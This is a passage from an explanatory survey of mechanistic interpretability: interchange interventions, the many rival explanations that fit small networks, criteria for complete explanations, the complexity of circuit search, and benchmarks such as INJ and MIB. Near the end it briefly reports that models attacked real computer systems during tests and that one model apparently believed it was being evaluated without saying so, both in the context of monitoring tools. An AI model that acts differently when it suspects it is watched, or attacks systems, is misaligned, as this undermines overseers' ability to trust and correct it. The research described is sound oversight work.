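They set the weights of a small network by hand so that four units in its first hidden layer carry Y₁ and four others carry Y₂. Suppose the *base* input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square. Y₁ is true and Y₂ is false, so the output is "false". The *source* input begins with a square and a triangle, so its Y₁ is false. Replacing the base's Y₁ with the source's makes Y₁ and Y₂ both false, which changes the algorithm's output to "true". To run the same test on the network, the researcher copies the activations of the four Y₁ units from the source run into the base run and checks whether the network's output also changes to "true".

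*Interchange-intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the score over many such swaps:

IIA = swaps where network and algorithm give the same output / all swaps tested

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory does not specify which interventions to test, so the researcher has to choose. For example, if the base and source are always the same input, IIA is ordinary accuracy. In the terms of the previous section, IIA is 1 minus the risk when μ is uniform over the swaps, ℰ contains the alignments, and D is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match.

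IIA is a stricter test than checking normal outputs, which is why some leaderboards for interpretability methods use interchange interventions. In the OR network, for instance, setting A to 1 amounts to copying A's value from a run in which X is 1. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an IIA of 100 per cent means that the algorithm exactly abstracts the network. But a different algorithm might also score 100 per cent.

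Networks often spread a variable over many units that also carry other information. Researchers can handle this by applying a reversible transformation to a layer's activity, swapping some of the new coordinates, and reversing the transformation. *Distributed alignment search* learns the transformation by adjusting it until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. According to *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), this method made interchange interventions practical for large language models.

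### Counting every explanation of a small network

Nobody can list all the possible explanations of a large model. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, therefore used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations in two ways.

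In the circuit-first search, they ran every possible circuit as a separate network, with everything else deleted, and kept the circuits that made no errors. For each one, they looked for ways to read its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, whose values match the units' activations. They found 85 circuits that made no errors, with an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 readings in total.

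In the algorithm-first search, they took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looked for groups of units that matched the intermediate gates with an IIA of 1. They found such matches for both algorithms, 159 in all. Interchange interventions therefore did not single out one algorithm or one location for it in the network.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks for which a search found no explanation. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

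Many of these explanations conflict less than the totals suggest. For one circuit in another XOR network, the paper lists all 24 readings. The thresholds show that one unit's activation falls as more inputs are on, so it has three levels, for no inputs, one and two. A reading has to convert these levels to 0 or 1, and the unit computes either "not both" or "neither", depending on which of two possible thresholds is used. Both descriptions are true of the unit, and the choice between them arises only because the search is restricted to logic gates.

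Other readings of this circuit use the same thresholds and differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of values that the network's inputs never produce. Similarly, of the 56 XOR formulas that the team tested on this network, the 4 that fitted form two pairs. The formulas in each pair differ only in whether a unit's high value counts as "true" or "false", and one pair just adds a redundant step to the other. The conflicts about location are more serious, because explanations that place the same gate in different units predict different effects from lesioning those units.

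It is hard to tell how much of this applies to large models. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network, with up to 128 units in a layer, to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so the whole network has at least that many if the earlier layers contain at least one. But small networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Language models perform many tasks, which might reduce the number of explanations for each task, but they are also far larger, which might increase it. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why.

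### Mappings flexible enough to fit anything

Méloux and colleagues matched each variable to particular units. Distributed alignment search allows transformations of a whole layer, so its class of explanations is much larger. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens if the transformation can be any reversible function. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, provided that four further conditions hold:

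- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as strings of text can.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, each input produces different activity in such a layer, so a sufficiently complex transformation can identify the input from the activity, compute what the algorithm would output after a given swap, and produce a pattern of activity that leads to that output. The transformation then carries out the algorithm's steps, and the network only has to preserve its input and be able to produce every output. The proof covers swaps whose values come from actual inputs, the kind researchers normally test.

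The theorem shows that such a transformation exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues tested whether it can, using three kinds of alignment based on individual units, linear transformations (rotations and reflections), and non-linear transformations computed by a reversible neural network. On a numerical version of the shape-matching task, non-linear alignments reached an IIA of over 80 per cent in networks with random weights.

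They also tested Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded whether the two names recurred in the same order or in reverse. With non-linear transformations, IIA reached 100 per cent in randomly initialised models of all four sizes. None of these models could do the task, and the two smallest could not do it even after full training.

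In another experiment, the team knew the right answer because they had trained it into the networks. They used two algorithms for the same logical function, where P, Q and R each say whether two lists of numbers are equal:

- (P AND Q) OR (Q AND R)
- Q AND (P OR R)

They trained some networks to carry one algorithm's intermediate values in particular units, and trained other networks to do the same for the second algorithm. The table gives the approximate IIA in the second layer, where they had placed these values.

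| Algorithm trained in | Alignment | IIA for that algorithm (%) | IIA for its rival (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (P AND Q) OR (Q AND R) | Linear | 100 | 75 |
| (P AND Q) OR (Q AND R) | Non-linear | Near 100 | Near 100 |
| Q AND (P OR R) | Linear | 100 | 65 |
| Q AND (P OR R) | Non-linear | 100 | 100 |

The linear alignments correctly favoured the algorithm that the team had trained in, while the non-linear ones almost or entirely erased the difference.

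A stricter choice of test data can help. In the main experiment on names, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer align the algorithm with a random model. In the trained model, non-linear alignments still scored perfectly and linear ones fairly high. But new data is not always enough to rule out a wrong algorithm. The tests with P, Q and R used freshly generated numbers, and the rival algorithm still fitted.

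Flexible alignments also have limits in practice. For an algorithm that stores the first of four lists of numbers and does everything else in one step, IIA stayed around 50 per cent even with non-linear transformations. The transformation could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but not 1.28 million, so it was probably not complex enough to do what the theorem allows.

Sutter and colleagues recommend linear alignments when researchers have reason to believe that the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, researchers must trade the accuracy of an alignment against its complexity, and there is no principled way to set the balance. Researchers who use probes face the same unsolved problem.

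### Does there have to be one right explanation?

A realist would reply that a network implements a particular algorithm, and that ties between explanations reflect what researchers don't yet know. The networks trained to implement a particular algorithm give this view some support, because the right answer did not depend on any interpretability method. But a realist needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls identifiability a precondition for realist claims. Some ties may also have no single right answer to discover. In the XOR network, no further fact could make "neither" the true description of the three-level unit and "not both" a false one.

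Others would choose the simplest explanation, as scientists often do. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi have developed criteria of this kind for interpretability, based on the virtues of a good explanation. Restricting alignments to linear ones is also a preference for simplicity, and it led to the right algorithm in Sutter and colleagues' experiment. But simplicity often leaves many candidates, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. In the OR network, preferring small circuits even rules out {A, B}, the only circuit that correctly predicts the interventions. It is safer to apply simplicity only to explanations that have already passed the interventional tests.

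For a pragmatist, a tie matters only if the rival explanations would lead someone to act differently. Méloux and colleagues cite a dispute over distributed alignment search as an example. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued that the method's interventions can activate dormant pathways and so produce an explanation that misrepresents the mechanism. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that the explanation still lets researchers predict and control the network's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues think researchers can resolve such disputes by stating what an explanation is for.

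That seems right, but an explanation that is useful for one purpose may not be useful for another. The circuit {A} is good enough for someone who wants a smaller network with the same outputs. Someone who removes A to stop the behaviour will fail, because B still produces it. A pragmatist still has to decide which questions belong in μ and check whether the explanation answers them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favours a pragmatic view, but warns that without a null model, an explanation can pass a test of usefulness even when there is nothing to explain.

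### Reporting a set of explanations

If a task is not identifiable, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits, not just the one the search returned. For the OR network tested only on normal outputs, the correct report is that either pathway is sufficient and both fit the data.

Such a report should also state the task: the behaviour and inputs, the questions, the allowed explanations and the error measure. If the researcher considered only a short list of algorithms, readers should treat that restriction as an assumption rather than a finding. The lowest risk among the allowed explanations shows whether any of them is good enough. Because the researcher estimates risk from a limited sample, the set should include every explanation that the data cannot reliably distinguish from the best one. Repeating the analysis with other random seeds, data sets and types of intervention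 shows how much the set depends on those choices.

With 910,000 explanations, it would be more helpful to report what they all have in common, describe two that clearly conflict, and name an intervention that would distinguish between those two. A full list would be useless to a reader. In a large model, researchers will have found only some of the explanations. Repeating the search with the parts already found excluded can reveal alternatives, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists.

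Suppose that two searches for the capitals circuit return the same MLP blocks but different attention heads. The researcher can report that the blocks appeared in both circuits and that the role of the heads is undetermined. The researcher could next swap the activations of each group of heads between the prompts about France and Italy, first separately and then together. If the answer changes to "Rome" only when both groups are swapped, each group can probably keep the answer at "Paris" without the other, and a circuit that contains only one of them is incomplete.

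## What a complete explanation must contain

A circuit that contains only one of two pathways to "Paris" is missing parts. Even a circuit with every relevant part would be a poor explanation if nobody could say what the parts do, in what order, and for which prompts. Researchers have made lists of what an explanation of a network should include and which tests it should pass. Three of these lists, from 2020, 2024 and 2026, together cover most of these requirements.

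### Claims that can turn out to be false

The 2020 list comes from Leavitt and Morcos, who thought that many claims about networks were too vague to be proved wrong. One very weak hypothesis, in their view, is that feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of how a network functions. No experiment could refute it, because nobody has said what the network would be like if it were false. "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons" is slightly better, but a search through thousands of units will find some by chance. The prediction that lesioning selective neurons lowers accuracy is better still, since it concerns cause and effect. They recommend the more demanding version already described for localizers, which also predicts damage in proportion to selectivity and tests selective neurons against directions that span many units.

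They also want researchers to test explanations on the people meant to benefit from them. In one study they cite, saliency maps did not help people predict how a network would answer questions about images, and in another the maps helped only slightly. The two later lists include no such test.

A claim can be falsifiable and still explain little, if it only identifies the units that matter.

### From a part that matters to a mechanism

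Vilas and colleagues take their standard from the philosophy of science, where a mechanism consists of parts, their activities, and their organisation in space and time. Many interpretability studies identify only the parts. Words such as "encode", "represent" and "produce" can hide this omission. For instance, "These MLP blocks encode facts about countries" does not describe any operation the blocks perform, although it sounds like an account of how a model recalls facts.

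Knowing where a network processes information may be of limited practical use without knowing what it does with that information. Vilas and colleagues cite work on GPT models in which researchers located the layers that carry a fact but could not reliably use this to decide where to edit the model to change the fact. They may have misjudged what those layers do with the information. In neuroscience, researchers had long known which brain circuits take part in processing speech, but they understood the separate parts better only after someone proposed the steps of the computation.

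### One fact at four levels

To show what a fuller explanation would look like, Vilas and colleagues work through factual recall at four levels.

**The computational problem.** A fact is a triple (S, R, A) of subject, relation and attribute, and it belongs to a domain D, such as political geography. The problem is then:

input: (S, R, ?)

output: an A such that (S, R, A) is in D

For (France, capital, ?), the output is Paris. The definition separates a *capacity* from the behaviour that suggests it. A model that always named a country's most famous city would also answer "Paris", but it would fail on Australia and Turkey. Researchers therefore need to test such cases before looking for a mechanism of recall. An explanation at this level should also cover why the model has the capacity. In a chatbot, for instance, users' need for true answers favours models that can recall facts.

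**The algorithm.** Their candidate, based on earlier work on language models, has five steps:

1. Boost the scores of words associated with the subject.
2. Boost the scores of words associated with the subject and relation together.
3. Boost the scores of words associated with the relation.
4. Combine the three sets of scores.
5. Output the word with the highest total.

With invented scores, and addition as the way of combining them, the steps might give:

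| Word | From "France" | From "France" and "capital" | From "capital" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| French | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Rome | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

"Paris" would rank first even without the joint boost, because it is the only word that "France" and "capital" each boost. The rival algorithm, which looks up "capital of France" as a single entry, would use only the joint boost. If a researcher removes the boost from "capital" alone, the lead of "Paris" over "French" should shrink from 3 to 1 under the five-step algorithm but stay the same under the lookup.

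**The primitive operations.** These are the basic building blocks from which the system assembles its algorithms. Vilas and colleagues suggest that each boost is the work of a *key-value memory*. Each key detects a pattern in the input, and the value paired with it supplies the associated information:

output = f(k₁ · x)v₁ + f(k₂ · x)v₂ + … + f(kₙ · x)vₙ

Here x is the activity at one word's position, each k is a key and each v is a value. The product k · x is large when the activity matches the key. If k₁ matches the pattern for "France", then v₁ might raise the scores of "Paris", "French" and "euro". A good candidate for a primitive needs theoretical support, plenty of evidence, and a way for the network to carry it out. Researchers have found key-value memories in both text and image transformers.

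**The implementation.** An MLP block has the right structure for such a memory, because its first weight matrix can hold the keys and its second the values, with each unit between them corresponding to one key-value pair. Attention layers could also implement the memory. Vilas and colleagues therefore propose, as an example of a testable hypothesis, that MLP blocks in the middle layers extract the subject's attributes at the position of the subject's words.

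Findings at one level limit what is plausible at the others. Suppose the attributes of France appear at the position of "France", but the model has to produce its answer at the position of "is". The algorithm then needs a step that moves information between positions, and attention heads are the obvious candidates for that step. Vilas and colleagues give the whole example as an illustration and ran no experiments on it.

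### Tests that a wrong explanation would fail

Vilas and colleagues also adopt the idea of a *severe test* from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test is severe if a false explanation would very probably fail it. Grace Lindsay's four-outcome scale records whether a prediction came true, but severity also depends on how likely the prediction was to come true even if the explanation were false.

Finding a key that responds strongly to "France" is a weak test of the key-value hypothesis, because some of the many keys in a random network would do so too. The hypothesis also predicts that the paired value raises the scores of French attributes. Checking both predictions together is a more severe test, because a random network could match both only by luck. Vilas and colleagues ask that predictions differ at least from those for an untrained model, and preferably from those of any plausible rival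 mechanism.

A test can be severe against one error and useless against another. The null-model test for probes protects well against mistaking an untrained network's properties for something learned, but it gives no protection against choosing the wrong mechanism in a trained network. A test's severity can also depend on a single choice, such as which kind of alignment to allow. When Sutter and colleagues experimented with two planted algorithms, linear alignments exposed the wrong algorithm, but non-linear ones could hardly have done so. The researchers could measure this only because they knew which algorithm was in the network. Vilas and colleagues likewise recommend checking methods on systems with a known design.

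They ask for three further kinds of evidence:

- **Failures.** A model may fail to name a capital because the fact was missing from its training data, or because the prompt was badly worded. On the key-value account, the missing fact should have no memory that boosts the right word. With the badly worded prompt, the boost from the subject should still be there, but something later should go wrong. An explanation that cannot distinguish these failures lacks a part or has one wrong.
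- **Natural conditions.** Researchers usually test recall with neat templates, while users write "whats the capital of france again" in the middle of a conversation about trains. The mechanism should account for recall there too.
- **Invariance.** If the model has a general capacity for recall, the explanation should hold for geography, politics and literature. Researchers usually also want it to hold for models trained from other random starting weights and for larger models. They should say which models they mean, since "GPT-3" and "transformers" are very different claims.

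### Five inferences and how to measure them

Hu and colleagues start from the evidence rather than the finished explanation, and ask what a researcher may infer from each kind of result. They first warn that every inference depends on how the researcher measured the result. Activation patching, for example, can give different results depending on how the researcher alters the input and which score measures the effect. Lesion results can also change with the choice of replacement value, so these choices are part of the evidence.

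Their five principles each concern one gap between a result and a claim about mechanism.

**The right object of study.** Researchers tend to assume that the mechanism lies in whatever their method examines, whether units, directions or circuits. Hu and colleagues would treat that assumption as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode the variables of a task from the whole population after excluding the individually selective neurons, so a study of selective neurons alone would have missed much of the information. But in networks that generate images, some individual units have an interpretable effect on the output. Researchers therefore have to compare units, directions and circuits to find out where the mechanism lies.

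**Used information and causal role.** The next two principles are the familiar distinctions between information that is present and information the network uses, and between whether a part matters and what it does. To explain what a part does, the researcher should also predict where and when the effect of an intervention will appear.

**Organisation.** Even if researchers know what each part does, they may not know how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement. Activity in a motor area on both sides of the brain predicted the movement during the delay, which is compatible with several arrangements. In simplified form, they make these predictions about whether the activity recovers after a brief silencing:

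| Where the plan is held | One side silenced | Both sides silenced |
|---|---|---|
| In each side separately | No recovery | No recovery |
| In both sides, each needing the other | No recovery | No recovery |
| In both sides, each able to restore the other | Recovery | No recovery |
| In another area that keeps resending it | Recovery | Recovery |
| Observed | Recovery | No recovery before the movement |

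Silencing one side ruled out the arrangements in which that side could not recover. It could not rule out the possibility that another area keeps resending the plan, which Hu and colleagues do not discuss, so the researchers also needed to silence both sides. Of these explanations, only mutual restoration fits both results. The evidence is not conclusive, because silencing both sides is a larger disturbance and the area might recover from it more slowly. Hu and colleagues also advise perturbing the paths between components, which here would mean the connections between the two sides.

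The same logic applies to the two groups of attention heads in the capitals circuit, but self-repair complicates the measurement because it can begin within the same run.

**Invariance.** Hu and colleagues agree with Vilas and colleagues that a good explanation should carry over to other conditions, and add that researchers should ask which parts of it carry over. They cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay much the same across training and model sizes while the components that implement it change. Similarly, sparse autoencoders from separate training runs may find different individual features but the same overall subspaces. In such cases the researcher should return to the first question and choose a more abstract object of study, so the five principles form a cycle.

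### The criteria side by side

| Criterion | What it asks | A test | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | What result would count against the claim? | State the prediction and a rival beforehand | Leavitt and Morcos |
| Use to people | Does it help anyone anticipate the network? | Have people predict outputs with and without it | Leavitt and Morcos |
| Measurement | Does the result depend on the method's settings? | Repeat with other replacement values and scores | Hu and colleagues |
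| Object of study | Are these the right parts? | Compare units, directions and circuits | Hu and colleagues; Leavitt and Morcos |
| Capacity | What problem does the network solve? | Try cases where a shortcut would fail | Vilas and colleagues |
| Used information | Does the output depend on what a probe finds? | Remove or swap the information | Hu and colleagues |
| Role | What operation does each part perform? | Predict what changes and what does not | Vilas and colleagues; Hu and colleagues |
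| Organisation | How do the parts depend on one another? | Perturb them separately and together | Vilas and colleagues; Hu and colleagues |
| Severity | Would the test have exposed a false explanation? | Apply it to untrained networks and known designs | Vilas and colleagues |
| Failures | Does it account for the network's errors? | Compare unlearned facts with bad prompts | Vilas and colleagues |
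| Natural conditions | Does it hold outside the laboratory? | Use prompts from ordinary users | Vilas and colleagues |
| Invariance | What stays the same elsewhere? | Change the topic, training run and model size | Vilas and colleagues; Hu and colleagues |

The lists agree more than they conflict, and they differ mainly on where to start. Vilas and colleagues want the capacity defined early, although they recommend working from the components at the same time. Hu and colleagues let researchers begin with any promising object and revise the choice later. Defining the capacity is easy for capitals but harder for deception, the main example He and colleagues use, because researchers have not settled even what would count as lying in an AI system. He and colleagues note that most research on deception has concentrated on implementation, so researchers may be looking for the circuit behind something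 they have not defined.

None of these papers sets a threshold for passing or applies all the tests to a single explanation. No criterion guarantees a unique explanation, because identifiability depends on which questions and candidate explanations the researcher allows.

### The cost of finding circuits

A more basic objection is that some complete explanations may take too long to find. A network with 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰ possible circuits, or about 10³⁰, so nobody can try them all. Finding a complete explanation would require a cleverer search, if one exists.

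*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies this mathematically for multi-layer perceptrons, the kind of network in a transformer's MLP blocks. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Nobody knows such an algorithm for any *NP-hard* problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The table gives some of the paper's results.

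| What the researcher wants to find | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| A circuit of at most k units that gives the network's output on one input | NP-hard |
| The same, for every possible input | NP-hard, and probably harder still |
| At most k units whose removal changes the output on one input | NP-hard |
| At most k units that include a member of every sufficient circuit | NP-hard |
| Units that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Tractable |
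| A sufficient circuit of any size, with one unit it cannot do without | Tractable |

A localizer essentially finds selective units. This is one of the easiest problems to solve, but the solution may explain little about how the network works. Several of the hard problems remain hard in shallow networks, and accepting an approximate answer does not help much either. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, under the usual conjectures about hard problems, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest one.

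Earlier work had reached similar conclusions about brains. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) is about finding the smallest part of a neural circuit that can reproduce the behaviour of the whole. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) argue that explaining cognition from circuits would remain intractable even if neuroscientists overcame all their practical obstacles. Adolfi and colleagues regard the earlier proofs about abstract biological networks as too general to settle the matter for artificial ones, so they produced new proofs.

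The last row of the table describes a *quasi-minimal* circuit. It reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one unit whose removal would break that behaviour, but it may also contain any number of useless units. A simple way to find one is to start with the whole network and remove units one at a time, without putting any back. If the behaviour is absent once every unit has gone, some removal must have broken it. The circuit just before that removal is quasi-minimal, because it needs the unit removed next. For 100 units, this takes at most 100 tests.

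Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of automated circuit searches. A popular method tests one component at a time and discards it if the effect is small. Such a search is fast, so it probably can't solve the hard problems, but it works well for finding quasi-minimal circuits. The Space Invaders network shows how useless parts can survive. A search that began with the self-connection of neuron 0 would keep it, because cutting it alone makes the agent freeze. The search could then discard the connection from −4, making the self-connection unnecessary, but a single pass would not go back to check. Such leftovers could be one reason Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in a published circuit.

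There are several replies, some from Adolfi and colleagues. The proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. For a single input, researchers can translate many of the hard problems into *satisfiability*, a standard logic puzzle that existing programs often handle well in practice. Researchers can also look for less than a whole circuit. An engineer who wants to disable a behaviour, for example, may need to find only one unit that the circuit depends on, provided that no other circuit takes over.

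Another reply is that checking a circuit can be much easier than finding one. A single run shows whether a proposed small circuit gives the right output for the prompt about France. Researchers who start from an algorithm, as Vilas and colleagues suggest, have fewer circuits to search through and can spend their effort on testing. (Adolfi and Vilas worked on both papers and present the two approaches as complementary.) But nobody can run every possible prompt, so claims about natural conditions and invariance will usually rest on samples, as they do in other sciences.

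### Levels that blur

The four levels may also be less distinct than the example of factual recall suggests. Vilas and colleagues accept this for the middle two, algorithms and primitives. In computer science a problem differs from an algorithm, and the implementation is described in its own terms, such as layers and heads. But algorithms and primitives both consist of operations, and only evidence can show which operations are basic. "Boost the words associated with France" is a step in their algorithm, but someone who found the same step in many other tasks might call it a primitive. David Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed four levels in 1976, and later versions dropped the third.

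This seems a minor problem, because the researcher can test the same predictions whatever the step is called. It would be more serious if no parts of the network matched the steps. Neuroscientists rarely find a one-to-one match between circuits and the functions they carry out, and projects to map the brain in detail disappointed people who expected the maps to reveal how it thinks. If researchers keep the levels separate, they can at least report that an algorithm fits the network's behaviour but that nobody has found the parts responsible.

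He and colleagues add that one study can rarely cover every level, and ask only that researchers state which level their claim concerns. The claims "this model can complete sentences grammatically", "it finds the subject and then matches the verb" and "these units carry the subject's number" need different evidence, and a study can establish one without the others.

### When a partial tool is enough

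Some of the largest interpretability teams no longer make complete explanations their main goal. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand its models' mechanisms fully, but in December Jack Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Safety researchers increasingly need interpretability for problems that exist today. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss misbehaviour. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have done things such as attacking real computer systems during tests. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems.

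One tool of this kind comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two language models. One turns a pattern of activity into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the pattern from the description alone:

activity → text → reconstructed activity

Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. When the team used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model apparently believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. In a separate test, automated investigators studying a deliberately misaligned model did better with the tool than without it.

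By the criteria in the table, these descriptions are far from a mechanism, because they contain no algorithm and assign no roles to parts. Accurate reconstruction suggests that the text carries information about the activity, but not that the model uses that information. Training also does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods.

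The example suggests that a useful tool can do without some of the criteria but not others. Someone who wants a warning when a model suspects it is being tested doesn't need to know which attention heads are involved, but does need to know how often the warning is wrong (severity), whether it still works in ordinary conversations (natural conditions), and whether it will work on the next model (invariance). These three criteria matter more when the mechanism is unknown, because nobody can then predict where the tool will fail. Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to evaluate, improve and deploy techniques that monitor a model's internal activity.

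People who favour complete explanations can accept all of this. Vilas and colleagues allow for *mechanistic sketches*, which have gaps but can guide further research. They also say that other kinds of safety work are more urgent than interpretability. Colaço and colleagues argue that explanation comes in degrees and call completeness an unreasonable standard. Their argument concerns networks as models of the brain, but it also applies to explanations of the networks themselves, as long as researchers say which parts are missing.

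The change of priorities also reflects a judgement about what will be useful soon, and it does not prove that complete explanations are impossible. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more optimistic. Early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the image network InceptionV1. Cammarata finds that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret when the network has the same size and training data but a later, improved architecture, and believes that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. If that is right, researchers may have less trouble choosing what to study than Hu and colleagues fear. They would still have to show what each neuron contributes to a given answer and how the neurons work together, which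 they cannot do just by labelling each neuron.

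## Benchmarks that give explanation methods a score

To tell which of two interpretability methods is better, researchers need a score for each, which the lists of criteria do not supply. A benchmark produces scores by comparing explanations with a standard. Researchers have used three standards: a mechanism they planted in the network, the effects of interventions, and human perception. A high score means something different under each standard.

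### Planted algorithms

David Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a way to plant a whole algorithm. Their tool *Tracr*, released in 2023, is a compiler that translates a written program into the weights of a transformer. One of their examples reports, at each position in a string of letters, what fraction of the letters so far are x. For "xacx" the outputs should be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, an MLP block marks every x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and an attention head then averages the marks up to the current position. A circuit that leaves out either part is wrong, and the program proves it. (Shi and colleagues' two compiled circuits, the only ones to pass all their strict tests, came from Tracr.)

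Compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own coordinates, whereas trained networks usually spread a variable over many units that also carry other information. A method might succeed on a compiled network only because the network's mechanism is so tidy.

Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues tried to fix this in 2024 with *InterpBench*, a collection of small transformers that they trained to contain a given circuit. Their training procedure rewards three things:

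- the network gives the right answers;
- interchange interventions on the parts assigned to the algorithm's variables have the effect that the algorithm predicts;
- swapping the values of all other parts has no effect on the output.

Without the last requirement, the network could keep a second pathway outside the planted circuit, which would make the answer key incomplete. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network. But the training still forces each variable into an assigned place, and nobody knows whether ordinary training produces such an orderly layout.

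### Sentences written into chosen weights

In full-size language models it is easier to plant a memory than an algorithm. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, did this for their INJ benchmark, which is short for "injection":

1. Take a sentence that the model cannot have seen, such as a definition of the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The 156 sentences all define things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ends.
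2. Choose 0.1 or 1 per cent of the units in the MLP blocks at random, and train only the outgoing weights of those units until the model can recite the sentence.
3. Run a localization method, which names a fixed share of the units in each layer as responsible for the recitation.
4. Compute

recall = planted units that the method named / all planted units

For each sentence, the researchers start again from the original model and choose new units.

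They compared five methods. *Activations* ranks units by how strongly they respond, and *Zero-Out* lesions them one at a time. *Integrated gradients* estimates a unit's effect by tracking how the model's prediction changes as the unit's activation rises from zero to its normal value. *Slimming* and *Hard Concrete* come from research on shrinking networks. Both learn a mask over all the units at once, which switches off as many as possible while the model can still recite the sentence.

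A companion benchmark, DEL, uses passages that the models memorised in ordinary training, such as famous quotations and postal addresses. The units that store each passage are not known in advance, so the researchers lesion the units that a method selects and measure how much the model forgets of that passage and of others. The table gives results for Pythia-2.8B when each method selects 0.5 per cent of the units. For INJ, the planted share was 0.1 per cent.

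| Method | INJ: planted units found (%) | DEL: accuracy lost on the passage (points) | DEL: accuracy lost on other passages (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 86.7 | 53.2 | 10.5 |
| Slimming | 73.9 | 45.1 | 7.0 |
| Activations | 52.5 | 25.5 | 6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 30.2 | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Zero-Out | 26.6 | 25.9 | 2.5 |

A random choice of units would find about 0.5 per cent of the planted ones, so every method did far better than guessing. But the INJ figures are inflated, because each method selected five times as many units as the researchers had planted. When Hard Concrete selected only as many units as were planted, it found 48.5 per cent of the planted ones.

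Chang and colleagues believe that the two masking methods did best because they assess many units together. Zero-Out, which assesses each unit alone, did poorly even on DEL, where the score is the effect of a lesion. This fits the evidence from the Space Invaders network that the effects of single lesions poorly predict the effects of combined ones.

Comparing the two benchmarks also gives a rare check on whether planted mechanisms resemble learned ones. Chang and colleagues report that both rank the methods in the same order, but in this model the rankings agree only partly. The masking methods lead on both benchmarks, but Activations found nearly twice as many planted units as integrated gradients did, while lesioning the units it selected did less damage than lesioning those selected by integrated gradients. INJ therefore seems good enough to identify the best methods for finding memorised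 text, but a mediocre score on it is a poor guide to how a method will do on natural memories.

INJ's answer key is also less certain than Tracr's. The planted units receive input from ordinary ones, so a method may be marked wrong for naming an ordinary unit that the recitation needs. Training may also have barely changed some of the chosen weights, so the key may include units that hardly matter.

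One defence of planted answers is that they only need to set a minimum standard. *MedHal-Loc* (2026), a benchmark that plants errors in medical statements to test whether software can find them, describes its planted errors as a necessary-condition test. A method that cannot find one clean planted error is unlikely to find messier real ones. The argument mostly applies to networks too, though a method that suits trained networks could conceivably fail on a Tracr network because its weights are so unusual. Passing the test does not guarantee that a method will succeed on a mechanism that nobody planted.

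### Scoring circuits by their effects

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Aaron Mueller and colleagues, 2025), is the largest benchmark for mechanisms in ordinary language models. It scores explanations by what happens when researchers intervene on the model, so it doesn't require a known correct explanation for comparison. It has two tracks. In the *circuit localization* track, a method has to find the components and connections that produce a behaviour. In the *causal variable localization* track, a method starts with an algorithm and has to find where the model represents one of the algorithm's variables.

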